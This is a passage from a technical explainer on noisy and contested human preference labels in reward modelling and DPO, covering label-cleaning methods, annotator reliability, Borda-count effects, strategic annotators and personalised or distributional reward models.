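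A developer can also use an AI judge to look for flipped labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) had GPT-4o score both responses in a pair out of 10, and they treated the label as suspect if the rejected response scored higher. They put the cost of scoring the 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF at about $350.

Their other approach is a vote among six public reward models. Suppose a dataset marks the blunt response to the man whose father has cancer as chosen, and the models score the pair as follows:

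| Reward model | Blunt response | Tactful response | Votes against the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3.0 | Yes |
| B | −4.1 | −2.7 | Yes |
| C | 0.31 | 0.36 | Yes |
| D | 7.5 | 6.9 | No |
| E | 12.0 | 15.0 | Yes |
| F | 0.8 | 0.2 | No |

The models use different scales, so each vote depends only on which response the model scores higher, and model C's tiny difference counts as much as model E's. Four of the six votes go against the label. A majority rule, which requires at least four, would mark the pair as suspect, while a unanimous rule would leave it in the data unchanged. A developer who uses the majority rule can delete the pair or mark the tactful response as chosen.

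Votes from six models provide less evidence than six independent votes if the models make the same mistakes. Three of Yeh and Li's six models are versions of the same language model, Gemma-2-27B. If the six models' errors were as correlated as those of the nine judges Kohli tested, their votes would provide about as much evidence as two independent votes.

### Two models that check each other

A reward model that filters its own training data may keep the labels that fit its errors and so reinforce them. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, try to prevent this with collaborative reward modeling, which trains two reward models together. In each batch, each model selects the 70 or 80% of pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on that selection. The method also reorders the data before every pass so that pairs with large margins come first,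 which keeps the two models at a similar level.

The team flipped 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 64.4% |
| One model that filters its own data | 67.6% |
| One model, easy pairs first, no filtering | 71.5% |
| Two models that filter for each other, no reordering | 72.3% |
| Two models that filter for each other, easy pairs first | 74.4% |

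With the data in order, self-filtering did worse than no filtering. Without added flips, combining the scores of two separately trained reward models reached only 68.8%, compared with 77.6% for the full method, so a second model isn't enough by itself.

The collaborative method was only slightly better at detecting flips than an ordinary reward model. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% had flipped labels, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 40% for a random selection. Any reward model that has learned the general pattern can detect random flips fairly well.

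### An annotator's track record

When a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can also consider how often that person seems to be right. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a reliability η, the estimated probability that one of their labels is correct. If the language model in training gives the recorded choice a probability p, the probability that the label is correct is

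w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose an annotator chose a blunt response over a tactful one, and the model gives that choice a probability of 25%. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the probability that the label is correct, w, is 0.75, and the label counts mostly for bluntness. If the reliability is 0.6, w falls to 0.33 and the label counts mostly for tact. Training uses w as a soft label, then sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels, and repeats. In effect, this is the loss with the flip rate inside the logarithm, except that each annotator has a separate flip rate and the developer doesn't have to supply it.

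Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4. Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.5% with DPO, 28.1% with rDPO and 35.5% with RE-PO. UltraFeedback doesn't identify its annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%.

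The seven-point gain for Mistral depends heavily on the initial reliability setting. The gain came from a value of 0.9, while starting from 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave win rates of only about 31%.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' reliability before training, using pairs that several people labelled. Its method, RGPO, builds on a 1979 technique by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. The technique estimates how often each annotator answers A, B or tie for each possible true answer. It uses these estimates to infer the true answers, updates the estimates from those answers, and repeats until neither changes much. RGPO then drops the pairs inferred to be ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

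On MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the agreement weights, the win rate still reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from the inferred answers. The weighting is mild, since the formula never gives a pair less than half the maximum weight.

RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator's vote counted equally. Huang and colleagues describe the additional ties as ambiguous pairs that would have confused the model. But in many MultiPref pairs, annotators have strong preferences on opposite sides, and a method that infers one true answer can only treat that disagreement as a tie or an error.

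The reliability scores also need careful interpretation. The lowest ones on MultiPref mostly belong to people who labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the team treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. In both datasets, "reliable" means close to the inferred consensus.

### Removing suspect pairs or reversing them

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and the original, then scored the responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The table gives the average scores for the eight methods that use an AI judge or reward models to look for wrong labels.

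| Signal | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge | Reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap | Reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
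| Unanimous vote | Reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote | Reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removal scored higher than reversal in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and removal by majority vote had the highest score on every dataset. With seven other training methods, it also scored higher than no cleaning in 26 of 28 combinations of method and dataset. But with four other base models, it lowered the score in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

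Small differences in the table mean little. As Yeh and Li raised the share of HH-RLHF pairs removed by reward gap from 10 to 40%, the score went from 6.14 to 5.93 to 6.33 to 6.06. The scoring also somewhat favours voting, since one reward model is likely to give high scores to data that six others selected. When GPT-4o compared responses instead, majority removal came first only on HelpSteer2.

Some of the gain may come from the choice of prompts rather than the removal of wrong labels. One of the other methods selects prompts without using labels, keeping the 6,000 to which a tagging program assigns the most topics. It scored 6.72 on HH-RLHF, compared with 6.00 for the full dataset.

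#### Why reversal is riskier

Removing a correct label loses information, while reversing it creates a new error. Suppose 20% of 1,000 labels are flipped, and a detector flags 200 labels, of which 120 are flipped. The other 800 contain the 80 flips it missed. Removing the flagged labels leaves an error rate of 10%. Reversing them adds 80 new errors to the 80 missed flips, for an error rate of 16%. The second row of the table applies the same arithmetic to the detection rate that Zhang, Jing and colleagues reported.

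| Detector | No cleaning | After removal | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 20% of labels, 60% of them flipped | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| Flags 40% of labels, 83% of them flipped | 40% | 11% | 14% |

Reversing flagged labels gives a lower flip rate than removing them only if the reversed labels contain a smaller share of errors than the unflagged labels. Reversing keeps more data, however, so it could still be worthwhile when labels are scarce or the detector is very accurate.

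Some pairs also have faults that no label can fix. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions, and requests for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Both responses to such prompts tend to be generic or invented, so reversing the label still trains the model to imitate a response of that kind.

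#### The puzzle of PKU-SafeRLHF

On this safety dataset, the score was 6.32 without cleaning, 8.48 after removal by majority vote, 3.27 after removal by unanimous vote and 3.18 after reversal. Faulty pairs may explain why majority-vote removal beat reversal, since many of the prompts ask for something harmful and both responses may provide it. But the difference between removing and reversing can't explain why the two removals scored so differently. Unanimous vote removes only the pairs that all six models reject, and majority vote removes those and more. Removing the smaller set roughly halved the score, while removing the larger set produced the best result in the benchmark.

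The three bad results are also nearly identical, at 3.18, 3.20 and 3.27, and two other scoring models ranked the same three methods last, so the models trained with these methods probably did behave differently from the rest. They may all have started giving the same kind of response to harmful requests, but the benchmark gives only one result per setting, so an unlucky training run is also possible.

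Yeh and Li suggest that voting beats a single AI judge because two equally harmful responses tend to get mixed votes, which makes the pair more likely to be removed. Under their majority rule, however, such a pair should be less likely to be removed. If six models each guess at random, at least four reject the label 34% of the time, while a single guessing judge rejects it 50% of the time.

### Correcting labels during training

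Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, avoid a permanent decision about each pair. Their method estimates at every training step how far a label looks clean, flipped or tied, and adjusts the update accordingly. For each batch of pairs, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the DPO margin m of each pair, as in ordinary training.
2. Compare it with a running average of recent margins. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the pair is above or below that average.
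3. Give each state a score. Apart from a fixed starting preference for each state, the scores are z/τ₁ for clean, −z/τ₁ for flipped and −|z|/τ₂ for tied, where τ₁ and τ₂ are settings. Convert the three scores into weights that add up to one.
4. Mix three losses in those proportions: −ln σ(m) for clean, −ln σ(−m) for flipped, and ln(1 + exp(|m|)) for tied, which pulls the margin towards zero.
5. Blend the mixture with the ordinary DPO loss. The mixture counts for more when one state clearly leads, and for nothing during the first 7% of training.

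For a pair one standard deviation below the average, with the main settings (τ₁ = 0.55, τ₂ = 1.15) and equal starting preferences, the weights are 2% clean, 91% flipped and 6% tied. After blending, about 70% of the loss favours the reverse of the recorded label and 26% favours the label itself.

Because z is relative, some pairs will always be well below average. If the margins follow a bell curve, 16% of pairs are at least one standard deviation below the average, even if no labels are flipped. The method may therefore reverse correct labels on pairs that are merely difficult for the model.

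#### Results with injected flips

Cho and colleagues flipped 5 to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the data. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than those of a model trained with DPO without added flips, on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark.

| Method | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49% | 47% | 35% | 27% |
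| Dr. DPO | 51% | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| RE-PO | 47% | 48% | 41% | 39% |
| ROPO | 56% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| PLC-DPO | 67% | 66% | 71% | 62% |

PLC-DPO scored highest at every rate, but with 80 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. On two other datasets, the team compared each method with DPO trained on the same flipped labels and averaged the results over three benchmarks. PLC-DPO and ROPO scored nearly the same on both datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO scored 72% and ROPO 69% on one dataset, and 70% and 69% on the other.

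#### The 57 comparisons

The broadest test covers 57 combinations of training dataset, base model and benchmark. Each figure is an average win rate against DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means no improvement.

| Method | All 57 | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5% | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| rDPO | 55.5% | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% |
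| Dr. DPO | 50.3% | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% |
| RE-PO | 49.2% | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% |
| ROPO | 46.7% | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% |

PLC-DPO has the best overall average, but it makes almost no difference on Nectar and ORPO-mix, where the labels are comparatively clean. The order of the other methods depends on the dataset. ROPO is second on UltraFeedback but last overall. rDPO ranks second overall entirely because of its result on HH-Golden, and it is last on UltraFeedback. This rDPO may not be Chowdhury and colleagues' method, because Cho and colleagues credit it to a paper about length bias instead.

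Rankings also differ between papers, so a developer can't pick the best method from any one table. RE-PO clearly beat DPO in tests by Cao and colleagues but fell slightly behind it here. ROPO's loss did worse than ordinary training when Zhang, Jing and colleagues flipped 40% of labels, yet ROPO came closest to PLC-DPO when Cho and colleagues injected flips. In PrefCleanBench, the rDPO of Chowdhury and colleagues scored below plain DPO on all four uncleaned datasets.

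#### Which parts matter

The team removed one component at a time and averaged the win rate over four benchmarks.

| Version | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 59.0% |
| No tied state | 57.6% |
| No running average | 57.5% |
| Less weight for doubtful pairs, no correction | 53.4% |
| No flipped state | 51.6% |
| No initial delay or confidence check | 48.9% |

The tied state contributes little, probably because of how its weight is calculated. With equal starting preferences, the weight can never exceed one third, and it reaches that only when all three weights are equal and the method falls back on ordinary DPO. When the team scored a dataset in which they had replaced 30% of pairs with exact ties, the average tied weight was 9.4% on those pairs and 8.4% on the others. The flipped weight differed more, averaging 19.4% on the tied pairs and 12.7% on the others.

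#### Why reversal helped here

PLC-DPO loses almost all of its gain when the flipped state is removed, while in PrefCleanBench reversing labels usually lowered the score. One reason may be that PLC-DPO's reversals are partial and temporary. It can stop reversing a label once the model has learned more, whereas a cleaned dataset keeps the errors introduced by cleaning throughout training. Injected flips also make reversal look better than it would on ordinary data, because each has a correct label to restore.

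PLC-DPO may also help in ways other than correcting labels. It won 74% of comparisons on HH-Golden, where few labels should be wrong because the dataset replaces the preferred responses in HH-RLHF with better ones. PLC-DPO's reverse updates hold back the margins on pairs that the model fits poorly, which could help by limiting how closely the model fits its training data. The experiments don't separate this effect from the correction of real errors.

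The measured advantage also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced the reward model as judge for Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 2.4 points to a quarter of a point, though it still led by about six points on Vicuna.

### When a model confirms its own errors

PLC-DPO and RE-PO both use the model being trained to judge its own training labels. If the model begins with a mistaken preference, it will rate the labels that could correct it as unreliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. They report no sign of this in their experiments, all of which began with models that already followed instructions well.

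Cho and colleagues tested in several ways whether early mistakes in correcting labels cause later ones. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair got a higher flipped weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Delaying correction until 30% of the way through training left this figure unchanged and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. If early mistakes were causing later ones, a longer delay should have improved detection, so the unchanged figure is fairly good evidence that they weren't when flips were random.

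They also found that the flipped weight predicts where a reward model will disagree with the original label. They call this reward model independent, but it appears to be the same one that judged their main experiments. The result therefore shows that the method's corrections move labels towards those the judge would give, which would raise the method's win rate whether or not the original labels were wrong.

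Detection was much worse when the team flipped labels on hard pairs. The same measure was 29% when they flipped 5% of labels, 37% at 10%, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. Cho and colleagues warn against reading this measure as accuracy, because the rest of the data contains natural errors. Even so, at the two lower rates, the method rated flipped labels as more reliable than the rest. This would happen if the model already favoured the wrong response on those pairs, which is when self-confirmation is most dangerous.

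A second model offers limited protection. The two reward models of Zhang, Jing and colleagues learn from the same dataset, so neither can correct a bias that both have learned. Outside reward models don't learn from the dataset being corrected, but they may share a bias from their own training data.

### When the majority deletes a minority

A consistent minority can look just like a group of unreliable annotators. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators prefer tact, 30% prefer bluntness and the correct margin is 0.85. If each annotator chooses consistently on every pair of this kind, and all six voting models rank the tactful response higher, the models reject every label from the minority. Whether the developer then removes or reverses those labels, the resulting dataset always marks the tactful response as preferred, and the margin can grow without limit.

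Reliability estimates can produce the same result gradually. The table applies RE-PO's update rules to this example, assuming the model fully fits the soft labels in each round and treats all pairs alike. The model starts with no preference either way, and every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.9.

| Round | Model's probability for tact | Reliability of the 70% | Reliability of the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
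| 1 | 66% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 98% | over 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |

The second round is close to the true split, but nothing in the method makes it stop there. By the fourth round, the minority's estimated reliability is below one half, so the method counts their votes for bluntness as evidence for tact. Real training moves in smaller steps and annotators are rarely so uniform, so the process would be slower or stop early.

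Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. Their benchmark can't detect this, because a chatbot that always follows the majority would score well on it. The tests by Cao and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues can't detect it either, because they use injected errors or overall win rates, and neither measures the effect on a minority with a stable preference.

Knowing who gave each label could help developers distinguish careless annotators from people who share a minority preference. Careless annotators depart from the consensus in different ways, while people who share a minority preference depart from it on the same pairs and agree with one another about them. MultiPref records annotator identities, so a developer could look for such groups before deciding whose labels to discount.

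## How can a model represent disagreement among people?

A model can represent disagreement if it learns more than one score for each response. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model learns only one, so it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin between two responses' scores, as Fang, Han and colleagues point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). It therefore learns the same margin from a 70 to 30 split in favour of tact whether the annotators form two firm camps or are all undecided. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user wants a formal response and another wants a casual one, and the shared score satisfies neither.

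Comparisons also leave out whether the losing response was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Malaysians three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people accepting or rejecting each response. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won a majority, so picking a single winner would discard a response that most people accepted. Some of these prompts have more than one defensible answer. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated from 1957, when Malaya became independent, or from 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more winners. The 79% therefore reflects how readily people accepted responses, and is weak evidence that they judged from different cultural viewpoints.

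### Pooled labels and the Borda count

When a dataset compares only two responses, a reward model trained on everyone's labels gives the majority's choice the higher score. With three or more responses, the result can be less intuitive. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats on every ballot. For preference labels, this becomes

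Borda count of A = average, over all responses B, of the share of people who prefer A to B

where the comparison of A with itself counts as one half.

The proof depends on where training stops. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in A's score no longer helps, which requires

sum over B of σ(score of A − score of B) = sum over B of the share who prefer A to B

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is the number A actually gets. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly.

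Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. But for poorer students, this information may determine whether they can afford college. The table shows a version with three responses and invented numbers.

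| | Essay advice | Pell Grant | Campus sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each well-off student (60%) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Benefit to each poorer student (40%) | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Average benefit | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Borda count | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The reward model ranks essay advice first, although the grant information does more than twice as much good on average. A label records which response a student prefers but not how much is at stake for them, so a mild preference counts as much as an urgent one.

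The Borda count can also go against a majority. In another of the paper's examples, 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and A has the highest average benefit. B still gets the highest score, because 90% of people prefer it to C. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on how each does against C, so a developer could change the winner by adding or removing weak responses.

A better loss can't fully solve the problem, because the labels lack the necessary information. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everybody. Response B might be worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. B is better than A on average in the first case and worse in the second, but the labels split evenly in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues find, however, that the learned ranking matches average benefit when differences between people add the same pattern of random variation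 to every response. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, since it would favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

### Why annotators can gain by misreporting

Under the Borda count, annotators can help their favourite response by ranking its main rival below a response that nobody wants. The poorer students in the example prefer essay advice to campus sports. If they all label sports as better, the Borda count of essay advice falls from 0.70 to 0.57, and the grant information, still at 0.63, comes first. If the well-off students retaliate by labelling sports above the grant, essay advice wins again, but campus sports, everyone's true last choice, finishes ahead of the grant.

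*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest annotator can reduce average welfare to almost nothing, even under a method designed to maximise it. In the worst case, the annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. Strategyproof methods remove the incentive to do this, because no annotator can ever gain by misreporting. But the team proved that with k annotators, any such method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that the only strategyproof rules are those that follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

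One compromise is to estimate each annotator's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. An annotator whose value is already above the median can't change the result by exaggerating it. The method is approximately strategyproof, and its policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and labels increase. However, it requires a record of who gave each label, and it assumes that a policy can vary each feature independently of the others.

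The incentive to misreport also depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled training has the same average effect as choosing one annotator at random and following that person's wishes, provided the model picks between two responses with the learned probability instead of always taking the higher-scoring one. Nobody gains by lying when a randomly chosen annotator decides. The equivalence also assumes that annotators always choose the response they prefer, that each has the same weight on every kind of pair, and that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. All of this work examines what annotators could gain by misreporting, without measuring whether they actually do it.

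### How confident are reward models on contested pairs?

A reward model should be confident about pairs on which annotators agree and much less confident about contested ones. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and also tested whether reward models behave this way. They trained Llama-3-8B reward models on each dataset, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label separately. The table gives the average probability that the MultiPref models assigned to whichever response they favoured, measured on pairs not used in training.

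| Held-out MultiPref pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 |

With majority labels, the model was as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones. This is expected, because a three-to-one split and a unanimous vote produce the same majority label. Training on all labels made the model less confident about every kind of pair, including those on which annotators agreed. An average confidence of 0.66 may be about right for contested pairs, many of which split three to one or two to two, but 0.67 is far too low for unanimous pairs. The model seems to have learned how much annotators disagree overall, but not which pairs they disagree about.

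The result on HelpSteer2 was slightly better. A model trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5 scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs and 0.86 on ties. On MultiPref, AI judges were no less decisive on contested pairs. One judge picked a winner on 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

Several methods try to do better by replacing the single score. They need different records from annotators.

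| Method | Several labels per pair? | Annotator identities? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distribution of scores | Helpful | No | Ratings of single responses help to fix the scale |
| Scores for each group | No | Group membership | Enough labels from every group |
| Scores for each person | No | Yes | Dozens of labels per person |
| A set of reward models | Yes | No | A rule for using several models |

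### A distribution of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, describes the range of scores that different people might give a response. In one version, the reward model puts out a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a bell curve. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

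where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Training adjusts both outputs to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. A second version spreads the probability over ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposed camps with few people in between.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF. Annotators had judged half of this dataset for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the combined data doesn't see which standard applied. To measure the effect, the team calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

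r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict in the mixture, but r² for the same helpfulness labels was 0.89 in one and 0.63 in the other, so an r² means little by itself.

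The conflict was partly artificial, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They did this because harmful requests in the original dataset were mostly in the harmlessness half, so a model could predict the standard from the prompt. Real datasets may contain conflicts that are harder to detect, or none that matter as much.

They then used the spread of scores to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. Such a response tends to be both helpful and harmful, so its scores should vary widely. The cautious version uses the 1st percentile of each distribution instead of the mean. For a bell curve, this is μ − 2.33σ.

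| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

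The low percentile helped considerably, and the ten-score version nearly halved the ordinary model's failure rate while lowering accuracy by two points. Using the mean made results worse. If a developer used the percentile for everything, the most dissatisfied people would have something close to a veto. That may be sensible for dangerous requests, but on questions of tone it would favour responses that offend nobody.

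#### Finding the contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether distributions can also identify contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. Single-score models trained on majority labels did slightly worse than guessing, scoring 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. The bell-curve method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 and 0.57, but it predicted preferences with 53% and 57% accuracy, about ten points below the other models.

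The team then trained the bell curves on more detailed labels. A difference between two scores of less than 0.5 counted as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Because the same person judges both responses, the two scores tend to move together, and the method accounted for this. AUROC rose to 0.62 on MultiPref, a gain of 0.16 over the single-score model, with no loss of accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the distribution of annotators' ratings on a 1-to-5 scale reached 0.65, also a gain of 0.16, with a small loss of accuracy.

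These are useful improvements, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.65 still ranks the wrong pair higher about a third of the time. It is better suited to choosing what a person should review than to deciding how to train on each pair. Zhang and colleagues used it this way on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive and found 21 where people could disagree about whether to comply or refuse, and eight where the task was unclear. In the disputes over refusal, the benchmark's AI judge always preferred responses that complied.

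#### Can labels reveal the spread?

Fang and colleagues identify a weakness in these bell curves. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. For example, a 70% preference fits a difference in means of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1, but it also fits a difference of 1.05 with a combined standard deviation of 2. Since labels only compare responses to the same prompt, the scale could differ between prompts, which would make it impossible to tell which prompts are more divisive.

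Their solution is to ask two questions about each response by itself: is it above a low threshold of quality, and is it above a high one? If z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that match the two probabilities of a yes, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose people's scores for a response are normally distributed, and each person calls it at least acceptable if their score is above −1 and good if it is above 1. If 84% of people call the response at least acceptable, including 16% who call it good, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so people disagree more.

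In the experiments, however, the extra labels came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, not from groups of people. Each label reflects one AI system's rating of a response, so the learned spread need not match human disagreement. The labels may also help simply by passing on information from a stronger model. A Llama model with three billion parameters, trained on MultiPref, scored 73% on RewardBench with plain bell curves and between 78 and 82% with the added labels. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, versions with added labels scored 56 and 58%, below the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's 59%. The method looks promising for training better reward models, but the experiments don't establish that it measures disagreement correctly.

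### Scores for groups and individuals

A distribution can show that people disagree about bluntness, but not who wants it. A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can learn separate scores for each group. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes Group Preference Optimization as adding a small module to a language model and training the module on many groups to predict a new group's preferences from a few examples. But people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and narrower groups have fewer labels each.

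Personalised reward models adjust the score to the individual. Some use a person's past choices to write a short description of their tastes and add it to the prompt, while others store the tastes as numbers. *EpiPersona* (2026) uses this distinction to organise the field. VPL and PAL are both numerical methods. VPL condenses a few of a person's past choices into a hidden variable that the reward model takes as input along with the response, and PAL describes each person as a mixture of typical users.

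*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method called LoRe, whose mechanics are easy to follow. All users share a small number of basic reward functions, and each person has a set of weights that add up to one. Suppose one basic function values comfort and favours the tactful response by 2, while another values frankness and favours the blunt response by 2. For someone with weights of 0.8 on comfort and 0.2 on frankness, the margin for tact is

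0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

which means a 77% chance of choosing it. For someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the margin is −0.8 and the chance is 31%. Training fits the basic functions and everyone's weights together, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on each person's own labels. Contradictory labels from different people then no longer have to cancel out.

Sharing the basic functions greatly reduces the number of labels each person must give, since only a few weights are personal. But a model can learn these functions only from people who weight them differently. If every annotator balanced comfort and frankness in the same way, the model could not tell from any number of labels that these were two separate concerns. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that enough diversity among users is both necessary and sufficient for learning the functions.

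#### Too few labels per person

Personal scores are unreliable when they are based on few labels. If someone chooses the blunt response 70% of the time, a majority of three labels would suggest the opposite preference 22% of the time. With 11 labels this falls to 8%, and with 25 to under 2%. These figures are for a single quality, but people also differ over length, format and much else. MultiPref has about 175 labels per annotator on average, but some annotators gave very few.

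When a personalised model has few labels from a person, it usually fills the gaps with what is typical of other people. This is sensible on average, but a newcomer with unusual tastes gets roughly the majority's scores until they have provided more labels. If the model instead fitted the first few labels exactly, it might treat a slip or a passing mood as a lasting taste.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports that about 50 examples were enough to adapt a reward model to a particular set of preferences and then use it to train a language model toward them. Training a separate language model for every user would take a lot of compute. It would take less to have one shared model write several responses and use the personal reward model to choose among them.

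Personalised reward models are also difficult to test, because they can score well by recognising responses that almost everyone likes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) therefore builds pairs in which one response follows a particular user's criteria and the other violates them. Scores on this benchmark were better than scores on earlier ones at predicting how well a reward model would work in practice.

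### A set of reward models that votes like the population

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) represent disagreement without knowing who gave which label. They train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score a response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the cancer pair, models with 70% of the weight should score the tactful response higher, and the rest should score the blunt one higher.

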